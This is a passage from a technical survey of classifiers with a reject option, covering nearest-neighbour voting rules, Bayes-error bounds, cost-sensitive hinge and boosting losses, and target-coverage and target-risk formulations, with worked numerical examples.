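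Loizou and Maybank (1987), in *The Nearest Neighbor and the Bayes Error Rates*, make the same comparison for general k and k′, again at equal coverage. They give an explicit formula for the factor, which depends on k, k′ and the number of classes. The factor cannot be improved, because for some distributions the nearest-neighbour rule's error equals the bound.

These bounds compare the rule with an unknown optimum, so a user cannot use them to work out the error rate. The (3, 3) rule would answer 86% of inputs with a selective risk of 5% if every input had η = 0.95, but only 28% with a selective risk of 45% if every input had η = 0.6. The two numbers the user chooses are neither costs nor error rates.

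They are also limits. Devroye and colleagues include an exercise in which the limit is a good guide even for small samples. A single measurement x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the posterior probability of the first class equals x. With n examples, copying the nearest neighbour has an error rate of

1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

With ten examples this is already 34.4%, about one percentage point above the limit. Inputs with many measurements are harder, since even the nearest of many examples may be far away. Ben-Bassat and Leal (1977), in *ACALP Algorithm Selection and Application*, warn that the attractive properties the rule has in the limit may not hold for a limited training set. Finite-sample bounds on the errors among answered inputs came much later.

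### Choosing how many neighbours must agree

Hellman proposed a threshold on the neighbours' votes but did not suggest how to choose it, as Dalitz (2009) points out in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*. Tomek (1976) connected this choice to costs in *A Generalization of the k-NN Rule*, showing that a nearest-neighbour rule with an integer vote threshold approximates the rule with the lowest expected cost, and deriving how k and the vote threshold correspond to a threshold on risk.

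When k is large, the share of neighbours in a class is a good estimate of that class's posterior probability. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers when the largest posterior probability exceeds 1 − d, where d is the cost of refusing. A designer who sets d to 0.2 would therefore require about 80% of the neighbours to agree.

Nearest-neighbour rejection works poorly with few neighbours because the vote is too noisy. Both the (5, 4) and the (25, 20) rule require 80% agreement. At d = 0.2, Chow's rule would reject all of the hard half of the artificial case, where the best label has a posterior probability of only 0.6. The (5, 4) rule still answers 42% of those inputs, because four out of five neighbours often agree by chance, while the (25, 20) rule answers 3%. More neighbours give a steadier vote, but the examples have to be dense enough for all of the neighbours to lie close to the input.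 Otherwise the vote reflects a wider region rather than the input.

In applications, people usually set k′ by trial. Ben-Bassat and Leal chose it experimentally, according to how many misclassifications they would tolerate. Dalitz describes estimating either the error rate or the reject rate on data for several thresholds, then picking a threshold that keeps that rate below a chosen level. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020) gives a guarantee for a related problem, predicting a number instead of a class. The user chooses a reject rate, and the method abstains where it estimates that the outcome varies most. The guarantee limits the average gap between the chosen and actual reject rates, but not the size of the errors. That gap is at most a constant divided by √N, where N is the size of the sample used to set the threshold.

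### Estimating the Bayes error

The (k, k′) rule can also be used to bound the Bayes error, which is hard to estimate because the Bayes classifier is unknown. An ordinary classifier's true error rate gives an upper bound, but a lower bound is harder to find. Devijver (1979), in *New error bounds with the nearest neighbor rule*, obtained one from a nearest-neighbour rule that abstains.

With two neighbours, the joint error rate of the (2, 2) rule is the average of η(1 − η). This is never more than the Bayes error, which is the average of min{η, 1 − η}. For two classes and any odd k, Devroye and colleagues state sharper bounds using the ordinary majority vote and a stricter rule that requires one more vote than a bare majority. In the limit, the Bayes error is at most the majority vote's error rate, and at least the midpoint between that rate and the stricter rule's joint error rate.

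In the artificial case with k = 3, the majority vote has an error rate of 26.3% and the (3, 3) rule has a joint error rate of 8.4%. The midpoint of these two rates is 17.4%, so the Bayes error must lie between 17.4% and 26.3%. Its true value is 22.5%. More neighbours narrow the range, which is never wider than about 0.4/√k, or four percentage points with k = 101.

We can estimate both ends of the range from labelled test data if the training set is large enough for the error rates to be near their limits. The lower bound also requires the joint error rate, because the selective risk can exceed the Bayes error. If every input had η = 0.6, for example, the Bayes error would be 40%, but the selective risk of the (3, 3) rule would be 45%.

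### Inputs far from every example

Agreement among the neighbours is no evidence about an input that resembles none of them. Ben-Bassat and Leal met this problem in a missile-defence system designed to sort the objects in an approaching cloud into types of re-entry vehicle, decoys and tank fragments, using measurements such as temperature and tumbling frequency. In their example, an object's k nearest neighbours all belong to one class, but the object lies far from that class. The (k, k′) rule would assign the object to that class because the neighbours are unanimous. Ben-Bassat and Leal considered it more sensible to treat the object as a new type.

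To fix this, they gave each class a maximum distance. A training example counts as a neighbour only if its distance from the new object is within the limit for its class, and the system refuses the object if it cannot find k such neighbours. One way to set the limit is to measure the distances between all pairs of training examples in the class and choose a value that covers, say, 95% of them. Refused objects went to a further stage, which could create a new class. The refusals were temporary, because the system had to classify every object while there was still time for defensive action.

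Dalitz calls this second kind of refusal distance rejection, a term that dates back to Dubuisson and Masson (1993). It corresponds to novelty rejection in Hendrickx and colleagues' survey, while the (k, k′) rule performs ambiguity rejection. Estimated posterior probabilities cannot replace a distance limit, because they add up to 1 over the known classes and so assign no probability to an unknown one. Adding "unknown" as an extra class does not help either, because the training data contain no representative sample of it.

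Distance rejection is unnecessary in Hellman's theory, because with unlimited examples from the same distribution the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks to zero. In practice, an input may be far from every example because it belongs to a new class or because the training set happens to contain few examples like it, and a distance limit rejects inputs of both kinds. Chow's link between the threshold and the error rate has no equivalent for a distance limit, because that would require knowing how often unknown objects appear and what they look like.

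Dalitz tested distance-based rejection on two historic prints, where letters are often broken or touching. The method detected broken and touching characters well but was less reliable at detecting noise.

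## Learning under a stated cost: estimated posteriors, hinge losses and boosting

A designer who has chosen a cost of abstaining, d, still needs conditional errors to compare it with. The most direct method is to estimate the posterior probabilities from labelled examples, for instance with nearest-neighbour votes, and use the estimates in Chow's rule as if they were true. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule. Other methods skip the probabilities and search for a classifier with a low total cost, E + d(1 − φ).

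### Errors in the estimates

Some estimation errors are easy to repair. The overconfident classifier in the earlier example estimated every conditional error at half its true value but still ranked the groups correctly, so lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% would have solved the problem.

Errors that change the ranking are worse. Suppose a classifier of X-rays is overconfident only when it answers "pneumonia", and that inputs fall into four equally common groups:

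| Proposed label | Estimated conditional error | True conditional error |
|---|---|---|
| "pneumonia" | 5% | 10% |
| "pneumonia" | 15% | 30% |
| "no pneumonia" | 8% | 8% |
| "no pneumonia" | 18% | 18% |

At d = 0.2, Chow's rule with these estimates answers all four groups, at an average cost of 0.165. The best rule refuses only the second group, at an average cost of 0.14. No single threshold on the estimated error gives this rule, because any threshold that refuses the second group also refuses the fourth. If the classifier has to refuse a quarter of its inputs, thresholding the estimated error makes it refuse the fourth group, which leaves a selective risk of 16%, compared with 12% if it refused the second.

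As a remedy, Giorgio Fumera, Fabio Roli and Giorgio Giacinto proposed a separate threshold for each class in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. In the example, the classifier could withhold the answer "pneumonia" when its estimated error is above 10%, and "no pneumonia" when it is above 20%. A single threshold is the special case in which all the class thresholds are equal, so the best set of class thresholds can never do worse than the best single threshold. Fumera and colleagues report that the method had advantages over Chow's rule on remote-sensing images from several sensors.

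The remedy works only for errors that differ between classes. The designer must also choose the thresholds from data, and the thresholds that look best on a few examples may not be best on new inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener list this paper among those that offer no guarantee about the error rate.

### How much estimation errors can cost

In 2006 Radu Herbei and Marten Wegkamp proved bounds on the excess risk of classifiers that can abstain. Excess risk is the classifier's total cost minus that of Chow's rule with the true probabilities. For plug-in rules, the bounds depend on how accurate the probability estimates are and on how often the true posterior probability η(x) is close to d or 1 − d, where Chow's rule changes its decision.

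To see why those two points matter, suppose every estimate of η is within t of the truth, where t is small. The plug-in rule can then wrongly answer or wrongly abstain only if the true conditional error is within t of d. Each such mistake raises the conditional risk by at most t, so the excess risk is at most t times the share of inputs for which η is within t of d or 1 − d.

If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the estimates are within 0.05, that share is 20%, so the excess risk is at most 0.01, compared with an optimal risk of 0.16 at d = 0.2. In the five-group example, no conditional error lies between 10% and 25%, so a designer with d = 0.17 could use estimates that are off by almost 0.07 and still make every decision correctly.

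Herbei and Wegkamp also analysed empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the classifier in a given family that has the lowest total cost on the training examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener object that the main results for both methods become "meaningless" in the realizable case, where some classifier in the family labels every input correctly. Every η is then 0 or 1, so the optimal cost is zero whether or not the classifier may abstain, and the bounds therefore do not guarantee that a classifier with a reject option is any better than one without. Abstaining could still help a learner that has too few examples to identify the perfect classifier, but a comparison with Chow's rule does not show this benefit.

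El-Yaniv and Wiener add that the comparison may be "unfair", because their own results assume that a perfect classifier exists, whereas Herbei and Wegkamp's bounds also cover noisy labels, a much harder problem. The objection identifies a case in which the bounds are correct but give no useful information about abstention.

### A hinge loss with a steeper side

Empirical risk minimisation is difficult in practice because the cost of a decision jumps between 0, d and 1. A small change to the classifier usually leaves the total cost on the training examples unchanged, so a search procedure has no slope to follow. *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) replaces this cost with a convex surrogate loss, which standard algorithms can minimise efficiently.

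Write the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a score f(x), answers with its sign if |f(x)| is above a threshold γ, and otherwise abstains. The product z = y·f(x) is positive when the sign is right and negative when it is wrong. Support vector machines, a standard family of classifiers, use the hinge loss max{0, 1 − z}. Bartlett and Wegkamp made it steeper for wrong signs:

- 1 − az when z is below 0, with a = (1 − d)/d
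- 1 − z when z is between 0 and 1
- 0 when z is 1 or more

At d = 0.5, a equals 1 and the loss is the ordinary hinge loss. The slope on the wrong side is 4 at d = 0.2 and 9 at d = 0.1.

The slope makes the surrogate reproduce Chow's comparison of costs. For a given input, the expected loss consists of straight pieces that meet at scores of −1, 0 and 1, so one of those scores minimizes it. A score of 1 has a loss of 0 if the label is +1 and 1 + a = 1/d if it is −1, so its expected loss is (1 − η)/d. A score of −1 has an expected loss of η/d, and a score of 0 has a loss of 1. Multiplying all three by d gives 1 − η, η and d, which are the expected costs of answering "+1", answering "−1" and abstaining. With d = 0.2 and η = 0.7, these costs are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, so the best score is 0 and the classifier abstains.

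The surrogate is therefore consistent, meaning that the score function that minimises its expected value makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. The ordinary hinge loss lacks this property when d is below 0.5. Its best score is 1 whenever η is above 0.5, so inputs with η = 0.55 and η = 0.95 have the same best score, and no threshold can separate them.

A learned score function never reaches the minimum exactly, but Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that, with the threshold γ = ½, the excess in total cost is at most 2d times the excess in expected surrogate loss. At d = 0.1, a score function whose expected surrogate loss is within 0.05 of the minimum has a total cost within 0.01 of the optimum. The ideal scores of −1, 0 and 1 lead to the same decisions for any γ between 0 and 1, but with learned scores, the classifier rejects fewer inputs when γ is lower. Setting γ = ½ gives the best constant in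 the bound.

The minimum in this theorem is over all possible score functions. If the designer considers only straight-line functions and the true pattern is curved, the surrogate loss may stay far above its minimum however many examples there are. Bartlett and Wegkamp's main bound therefore has two parts. One is twice the shortfall of the best function in the family, and the other shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. How fast it shrinks depends again on the inputs near d and 1 − d. If the share of inputs with η within t of either point is at most proportional to t^α, then for the simplest families the second part shrinks in proportion to

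n^(−(1 + α)/(2 + α)).

The rate is 1/√n with no restriction on η (α = 0) and n^(−2/3) with η spread evenly (α = 1). At 10,000 examples, these are about 0.01 and 0.002, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constants.

Bartlett and Wegkamp emphasise that d should be known in advance. In medicine, they expect it to come from the cost of further tests and of delays in treatment. Knowing d in advance matters more here than for a plug-in rule, because d is part of the hinge loss and changing it means retraining the classifier. A plug-in rule needs only a new threshold on the estimated posterior probabilities.

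In *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008) derived a similar "double hinge" loss differently, by aiming for accurate estimates of η only near the two thresholds of Chow's rule. Their loss also allows different costs for the two kinds of mistake. Their experiments, which *Learning with Rejection* (2016) describes as preliminary, compared it with Bartlett and Wegkamp's method and with a naive rejection rule.

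### Separating the rejector from the predictor

All these methods use one function for two purposes. The sign of f(x) determines the label and its size determines whether the classifier abstains. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Boosting with Abstention*, used two functions instead, following the model they had introduced in *Learning with Rejection*. The sign of the predictor h(x) gives the label, and the classifier answers only when the rejector r(x) is positive. The loss for one example is

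- 1 if r(x) > 0 and y·h(x) ≤ 0
- d if r(x) ≤ 0
- 0 otherwise.

Thresholding confidence is the special case r(x) = |h(x)| − γ. If h can be any function, this form can still express the optimal rule, since h(x) = η(x) − ½ with γ = ½ − d gives Chow's rule. But a learning algorithm chooses h from a limited family, and the best predictor in that family may have large absolute values where its predictions are unreliable.

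Cortes and colleagues show this with one measurement x and linear predictors. In a version of their example with numbers added, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Below 0.3 the label is a coin toss, between 0.3 and 0.5 it is always +1, and above 0.5 it is always −1. The best predictor is h(x) = 0.5 − x, and the classifier should abstain when x is at most 0.3. But |h(x)| is the distance from 0.5, so a classifier that abstains when |h(x)| is small will first reject inputs near 0.5, whose labels are certain, and treat the coin tosses as safer because they are further away.

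At d = 0.2, refusing the coin tosses costs 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. With h(x) = 0.5 − x, the best threshold on |h| is zero, so the classifier answers everything, at a cost of 0.15. Training the line and the threshold together would lower the cost only to 0.10, because the best combination refuses everything below 0.5, including the inputs between 0.3 and 0.5 that a classifier could label perfectly. A separate rejector, r(x) = x − 0.3, is also a straight line and lowers the cost to 0.06.

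The advantage depends on restricting the predictor to straight lines. A curved predictor would take values near zero among the coin tosses and larger values elsewhere, so a threshold would be enough. Separate functions are therefore most useful when the predictor comes from a simple family.

### A surrogate for two functions

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules. It adds the rules one at a time and concentrates on the training examples that the current vote handles badly. In an earlier method by Robert Schapire and Yoram Singer (2000), the individual rules can abstain. For example, a rule might label a message "spam" if it contains a certain word, "not spam" if it contains another, and abstain if it contains neither. The combined classifier must still label every message. In Cortes and colleagues' algorithm, called BA, the combined classifier can abstain too,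 at cost d.

BA minimises an exponential surrogate:

exp(a(r(x) − y·h(x))) + d·exp(−b·r(x)), with a and b positive.

This is never smaller than the true loss. If the classifier gives a wrong answer, r(x) is positive and y·h(x) is not, so the first term exceeds 1. If it abstains, r(x) is at most zero and the second term is at least d.

The ratio b/a determines where the classifier abstains. At a single input, the expected surrogate is

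e^(ar)·[η·e^(−ah) + (1 − η)·e^(ah)] + d·e^(−br).

The best h is (1/2a)·ln(η/(1 − η)), which has the sign of the more probable label and reduces the bracket to 2√(η(1 − η)). Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero then gives

e^((a+b)r) = (b/a)·d / (2√(η(1 − η))).

The classifier answers when r is positive, and the best r is positive exactly when √(η(1 − η)) < (b/a)·d/2. Cortes and colleagues choose b/a = 2√((1 − d)/d), which makes the right-hand side √(d(1 − d)). The classifier therefore answers when η(1 − η) < d(1 − d). Because p(1 − p) increases as p rises from 0 to ½, this condition is the same as min{η, 1 − η} < d, which is Chow's rule. In a tie the classifier abstains.

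At d = 0.2, only b = 4a is correct. With b = a, the best r would be negative for every input with a conditional error above about 1%, so the classifier would abstain on all of them. With b = 6a, which is correct for d = 0.1, it would never abstain. As with the hinge loss, the cost has to be fixed before training.

### One round of boosting

BA sets a = 1 and builds both functions from a collection of base pairs, each a small predictor and a small rejector. The final h and r are weighted sums over the pairs, and each pair has a single nonnegative weight that applies to both its parts. BA minimises the average surrogate over the training examples plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights.

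At the start of a round, the algorithm calculates two numbers for every training example from the current h and r:

u = exp(r(x) − y·h(x)) and v = exp(−b·r(x)).

u is large when the classifier answers wrongly, and v is large when it abstains. The algorithm then finds the base pair for which a small increase in weight would reduce the objective fastest. It changes that weight by an amount given by a formula, updates h and r, and recalculates u and v for the next round.

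The experiments used base pairs called abstention stumps. A stump looks at one measurement and has two thresholds. It might vote −1 below the lower threshold, vote +1 above the upper one, and vote to abstain in between. To compare stumps, the algorithm charges nothing for a correct vote, 2u for a wrong vote and 2√(d(1 − d))·v for a vote to abstain. (Cortes and colleagues print 2u − 2√(d(1 − d))·v for the last charge. That appears to be a sign error, since it would make refusals more expensive as d falls, and the derivative of their objective gives the version used here.)

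In the first round, h and r are zero, so u and v equal 1 for every example. At d = 0.2, a wrong vote is charged 2 and a vote to abstain 0.8. Suppose ten training examples, sorted by the chosen measurement, have the labels

− − − − + − + + + +

A stump that never abstains makes at least one mistake, for a penalty of at least 2. A stump that abstains on the fifth and sixth examples makes none and has a penalty of 1.6, so the algorithm chooses it instead.

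The charges change during training. The table below shows three possible states of an example in a later round, again at d = 0.2.

| Current state of the example | Charge for a wrong vote | Charge for a vote to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly (y·h = 0.5, r = 0.2) | 1.48 | 0.36 |
| Answered wrongly (y·h = −0.5, r = 0.2) | 4.03 | 0.36 |
| Refused (h = 0, r = −0.3) | 1.48 | 2.66 |

The next stump gains most on the misclassified example by voting for the right label, and abstaining there carries only a small penalty. On the refused example, another vote to abstain is penalised more than a wrong label, so the search favours stumps that answer it.

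Each stump can only lower r, which favors abstaining, or leave it unchanged, so together they could push r too low. A constant pair that raises r for every input corrects this. Without the rejection terms, BA becomes a weight-penalized version of AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm.

Finding the best stump is fast, even though 1,000 examples allow about 500,000 pairs of thresholds for each measurement. Cortes and colleagues show that the total charge splits into a part that depends only on the lower threshold and a part that depends only on the upper one, so two passes through the sorted examples are usually enough. If the lower threshold comes out above the upper one, the algorithm has to check the pairs directly, but they found this was rare. The objective is convex, and they prove that the procedure converges to its minimum.

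### What the learning bound covers

The bound for BA depends on how flexible the base predictors and rejectors are, as measured by Rademacher complexity. A family's Rademacher complexity is how well, on average, its functions can match random signs assigned to m randomly drawn inputs, when the best-matching function is chosen for each draw. It is zero for a single fixed function and close to 1 for a family that can reproduce any pattern of signs.

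Let C(H) and C(R) be the complexities of the base predictors and base rejectors, and let S be the average surrogate loss on the training examples after dividing h and r by a constant ρ > 0 chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every weighted combination whose weights add up to 1 satisfies

E + d(1 − φ) ≤ S + (2/ρ)·C(H) + (2(1 + b)/ρ)·C(R) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

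The number of rounds does not appear in the bound, so adding stumps does not by itself loosen it. A lower abstention cost d does loosen it, because b grows as d falls. The factor in front of C(R) is 10/ρ at d = 0.2 and about 42/ρ at d = 0.01.

A bound above d is of little use, since a classifier that always abstains has a cost of exactly d. Keeping the bound below d is hard on noisy data. For an input whose conditional error equals d, the expected surrogate is at least 2√(d(1 − d)) + d, which is 1.0 at d = 0.2, although the input's true cost is only 0.2. The bound is informative when most inputs are easy enough for the surrogate to be small.

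It also limits only the total expected cost, not the selective risk, because the same total can come from many errors or many refusals. An ensemble method by Yoav Freund, Yishay Mansour and Robert Schapire (2004) has separate limits on errors and refusals. It takes a weighted average over a family of classifiers and abstains when the average is close to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that if the best classifier in the family has an error rate of ε, then for large samples the method's error rate is at most about 2ε and its reject rate at most about 5ε. They believe these were the first bounds on both rates.

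### How BA performed

Cortes and colleagues compared BA with two other algorithms, DHL and TSB, on six small data sets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine-learning repository. They ran 200 rounds of boosting at each of ten costs from 0.05 to 0.5, and repeated everything five times with different random splits of the data. DHL and TSB both abstain when a single score is too small. DHL minimises Bartlett and Wegkamp's hinge loss, while TSB trains ordinary AdaBoost and then searches for the best threshold on its score.

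The appendix gives detailed results for costs up to 0.45. Its "classification error on non-rejected points" is the joint error rate, since adding d times the reject rate to it gives the reported total cost. The selective risks below are this rate divided by coverage. All figures are for d = 0.2.

| Data set | Examples | Cost, BA | Cost, DHL | Cost, TSB | Reject rate, BA | Selective risk, BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
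| banknote | 1,372 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| skin | 400 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.052 | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| cod | 369 | 0.065 | 0.175 | 0.090 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| australian | 690 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.168 | 17.7% | 9.2% |
| pima | 768 | 0.172 | 0.238 | 0.195 | 33.0% | 15.8% |
| haberman | 306 | 0.214 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 21.6% | 21.8% |

Across the six data sets and nine costs, BA has a lower total cost than DHL in 46 of 54 comparisons. It has the lowest total cost of the three methods in 32, with two ties. TSB does best on the banknote data at every cost except 0.35, and DHL does best on haberman at costs of 0.35 and above. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

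On haberman at d = 0.2, all three methods did worse than a classifier that always abstains, which would cost 0.2. BA also failed to beat this baseline in several other cases. On pima, it abstained on every input at d = 0.05 and d = 0.1. At d = 0.15 it abstained on 32% of inputs, with a selective risk of 16%, and its total cost was 0.157, slightly above the 0.15 cost of always abstaining. Chow's rule with true posterior probabilities keeps both selective risk and total cost at or below d, but this isn't guaranteed for a learned classifier.

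The baselines may have been weaker than they needed to be. On pima at d = 0.45, where refusing costs nearly as much as guessing at random, TSB refused about 92% of the inputs and had a total cost of 0.422, while DHL refused only 3% and had a cost of 0.260. This is probably because the lowest threshold tried was 0.08, and if most AdaBoost scores were smaller than that, TSB could not answer more often. DHL ran with a fixed limit on the size of its score function, which Bartlett and Wegkamp leave to the designer. The results show that BA can work well on small problems, but they are weak evidence that a separate rejector beats a well-tuned threshold.

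In their published reports, reviewers for NIPS (the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS) raised related doubts about *Boosting with Abstention* (2016). Several thought the data sets were too few or too small, and one complained that the paper hardly discussed its tables of errors and refusals. Cortes and colleagues also ran BA on 10,000 photographs of boats and horses, but did not report BA's error rate. DHL did not finish training on samples of that size.

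One reviewer asked whether the problem needed a special algorithm, since abstaining could be a third output with its own cost, and general boosting methods for unequal costs might then apply. The answer in the paper's appendix is that abstention is not a real class, because no training example has "abstain" as its true label. This does not fully answer the reviewer, because a table of costs for two true labels and three outputs needs no such examples. Later work on problems with many classes used both approaches.

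### More than two classes

With n classes, one option is to score "abstain" alongside the n labels and abstain when its score is the highest. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag introduced a consistent surrogate for this score-based approach in 2020. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, argue that a separate rejector can be simpler. Their example is like the earlier one but has two measurements instead of one. One straight line separates points where both labels are equally likely from points where the label is certain, and a second line separates the two classes among the certain points. A linear predictor and a linear rejector solve the problem exactly, but linear scores for the two labels and "abstain" cannot, because the abstention score must exceed both label scores, and the boundary where it does so has the wrong shape.

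BA's surrogate is hard to extend to many classes. The natural generalisation multiplies an ordinary multi-class loss by e^(αr) and adds a term for refusals, as BA's surrogate does. The best r at each input then depends on the lowest expected multi-class loss achievable there. Chow's rule depends only on the conditional error, and Mao and colleagues prove that a surrogate of this form can be consistent only if this lowest value also depends only on the conditional error. With two classes it always does, because the larger posterior probability determines the other.

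The multi-class exponential loss fails the test. Its lowest expected value is (√p₁ + … + √pₙ)² − 1, where p₁ to pₙ are the posterior probabilities. An input with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and another with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 both have a conditional error of 20%, so Chow's rule answers both at d = 0.25. Their lowest expected losses, however, are 0.80 and 1.33. If the surrogate uses the ratio that is correct for two classes, the limit is 2√(d(1 − d)), or 0.87, so the classifier answers the first input and refuses the second.

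Mao and colleagues found three losses that pass this test, settling a question that Ni and colleagues had left open in 2019. The simplest is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the true label. Its lowest expected value equals the conditional error. The guarantees hold even when the surrogate loss is still above its minimum, but they can be loose. With ten classes, bringing the simplest loss within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees only that the total cost is within 0.2 of the optimum. This loss is also hard to minimise in practice, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the other two have problems too.

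Their second method avoids these difficulties by training in two stages. The designer first trains a predictor with any standard loss, or takes one that already exists, and leaves it unchanged. The rejector then learns from a loss that can take the form

e^(r(x)) if the predictor is wrong and 0 if it is right, plus d·e^(−r(x)).

If the predictor's conditional error at x is e, the expected loss is lowest at r(x) = ½ ln(d/e), which is positive exactly when e is below d. The rejector thus applies Chow's comparison to the actual predictor's error, which may be larger than that of the best possible predictor. The rejector must be trained on examples that the predictor has not memorised, because if the predictor labels every training example correctly, the first term is always zero and the rejector learns never to abstain.

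The guarantee for the two-stage method adds the predictor's shortfall to the rejector's. The bound on the rejector's shortfall involves dividing its excess loss by d, the cost of a refusal, so it weakens when d is small. Mao and colleagues report that the two-stage method consistently outperformed the best score-based losses on three datasets of small images, while the single-stage method did about as well as those losses.

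They also prove a result for the case that El-Yaniv and Wiener had raised against the earlier bounds, in which some predictor and rejector in the chosen families together have zero total cost. Ordinary consistency concerns the best of all possible functions, so it does not ensure that a search limited to these families will find such a pair. For both of Mao and colleagues' methods, under mild conditions on the losses and families, driving the surrogate loss to its minimum within the families also drives the total cost to zero. A pair with zero total cost can abstain only where abstaining is free, since every refusal with a positive cost adds to the total. Most of their results allow the cost of abstaining, d, to depend on the input, as it would if some X-rays took a radiologist much longer to read than others.

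## Fixing a target instead of a cost: the same rule with different promises

The hinge loss and the boosting method above both need the cost of abstaining, d, before training starts. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) found in simulations that the number of refusals depended heavily on this cost. Pietraszek concluded that the cost-based method is hard to apply when the designer can only estimate the cost, and posed two alternatives. The target-coverage problem limits how often the classifier may abstain, and the target-risk problem limits its selective risk. Pietraszek's versions allow some errors to cost more than others.

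Both problems measure errors on answered inputs only. A classifier that abstains at random therefore scores the same as one that always answers, as Pietraszek (2007) points out in *On the use of ROC analysis for the optimization of abstaining classifiers*. To score better, a classifier has to abstain on the difficult inputs.

### Reasons for a cost and reasons for a target

Stating a cost works well when the price of a refusal is known. Suppose a telephone system passes a call to an operator when it is unsure which department the caller wants. If the operator's time costs $1 per call, a misrouted call costs $5 and a correctly routed one costs nothing, then d = 0.2. The company can hire enough operators to handle however many calls the system passes on, so it has no reason to fix that number in advance.

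The abstention rate does matter when reviewers are scarce. In Pietraszek's example, a computer-security system receives c alerts per minute and its one analyst can examine m of them, so the classifier may abstain on at most m/c of the alerts. With 20 alerts per minute and an analyst who can handle 3, the limit is 15%. This assumes that alerts arrive steadily. If they arrive in bursts, an analyst working at full capacity falls further behind over time, so the limit should be somewhat lower.

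In a second example, a contract with a customer caps the average cost of missed attacks and false alarms. The best automatic classifier exceeds the cap, so the security company wants to send as few alerts as possible to a human expert while keeping within it. This is the target-risk problem. A target also helps when errors and refusals have no common unit, as with missed pneumonias and radiologists' hours. Some judgement about costs is still needed, because Pietraszek's method requires the cost of a missed attack relative to a false alarm.

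### The risk-coverage plane

El-Yaniv and Wiener compare the three formulations on one diagram, which swaps the axes of the risk-coverage curve to put selective risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical. They call a point achievable if some learning algorithm can produce, with high probability, a classifier with at least that coverage and at most that risk. The best achievable points form a curve that runs from the highest coverage (possibly zero) achievable without errors to ordinary classification, which has full coverage and the lowest risk possible there.

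On this diagram, a target risk is a vertical line, and the designer wants the highest achievable point on or to the left of it. A target coverage is a horizontal line, and the designer wants the leftmost achievable point on or above it.

A stated cost forbids nothing. Writing R for selective risk and φ for coverage, the total cost is

Rφ + d(1 − φ) = d − φ(d − R).

Points with the same total cost form a contour, and the designer looks for the point on the curve that lies on the lowest-cost contour. As long as R is below d, the total cost falls when coverage rises or risk falls.

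### Why one rule solves all three problems

Franc and colleagues prove that if the distribution of inputs and labels is known, the same kind of rule solves all three problems. The rule outputs the Bayes classifier's label when the conditional error is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. If many inputs lie exactly at the threshold, the rule may have to label a random fraction of them.

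Parts of this result are older. Chow's 1957 paper covered a fixed reject rate, under a continuity assumption that Shekhar and colleagues later removed for two classes. Vojtech Franc and Daniel Prusa solved the target-risk problem in *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* (2019). The later paper treats both targets together, for any number of classes and any table of error costs.

The predictor is the easy part of the proof. If we replace any solution's labels with those of the Bayes classifier and leave the rejector unchanged, coverage stays the same. The conditional error cannot rise at any answered input, so selective risk cannot rise either.

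For a target coverage, the optimal rule answers the inputs with the lowest conditional error, up to a threshold. Suppose a rule instead answers some inputs with a conditional error of 25% while refusing equally many with a conditional error of 10%. Swapping the two sets would reduce errors without changing coverage, so the original rule was not optimal. Only a rule that answers the safest inputs first can't be improved this way.

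A target risk works like a budget. Let e(x) be the conditional error at x, g(x) the probability that the classifier answers, and λ the target. Selective risk is at or below λ exactly when

the average of g(x)·(e(x) − λ) over all inputs is at most 0.

Answering an input whose risk is below the target adds to the budget, and answering one whose risk is above it uses some of the budget up. Every answer adds equally to coverage, so the classifier should answer the least risky inputs first.

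The five groups in the example are equally common and have conditional errors of 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 45%. With a target risk of 8%, the first two groups are 7 and 4 points below the target and the third is 2 points above it, which leaves a surplus of 9 points. The fourth group is 17 points above the target, so the classifier can answer 9/17 of it, or about 53%, without exceeding the target. Coverage is then 60% + 0.53 × 20% = 70.6%, and selective risk is exactly 8%. A target coverage of 70.6% gives the same rule. With a target coverage of 80%, the classifier answers the whole fourth group and has a selective risk of 10%.

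Any way of dividing the fourth group, random or not, is equally good if its members have the same conditional error, because the theorem fixes only how much of the group gets an answer. A hospital unwilling to treat identical X-rays differently would have to abstain on the whole group and accept 60% coverage, with a selective risk of 5%. With continuous measurements, this problem usually disappears because almost no inputs lie exactly at the threshold.

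Some risk targets are impossible to meet. In this example, no classifier that answers any inputs can have a selective risk below 1%. Any coverage target up to 100% can be met, however poor the answers are.

The theorem also covers predictors other than the Bayes classifier. For any fixed predictor, the best rejector puts a threshold on that predictor's conditional error. Franc and colleagues add that the rejector can instead use any score that puts the inputs in the same order as the conditional error, provided the designer can find the right threshold.

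### The cost behind a target

The threshold in the 8% example is 25%, because the classifier answers part of the fourth group, whose conditional error is 25%. This threshold is also the implied cost of abstaining. At d = 0.25, answering an input from the fourth group has the same expected cost as refusing it, so the rule is also optimal for that stated cost. Its total cost is 0.056 + 0.25 × 0.294 = 0.13, and the total would be the same if the classifier answered all of the fourth group or none of it.

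A short calculation shows why a rule that is optimal for a cost also solves the target problems. Let E, φ and R be the joint error rate, coverage and selective risk of the best rule for a cost d. A rival with joint error rate E′ and coverage φ′ cannot have a lower total cost, so

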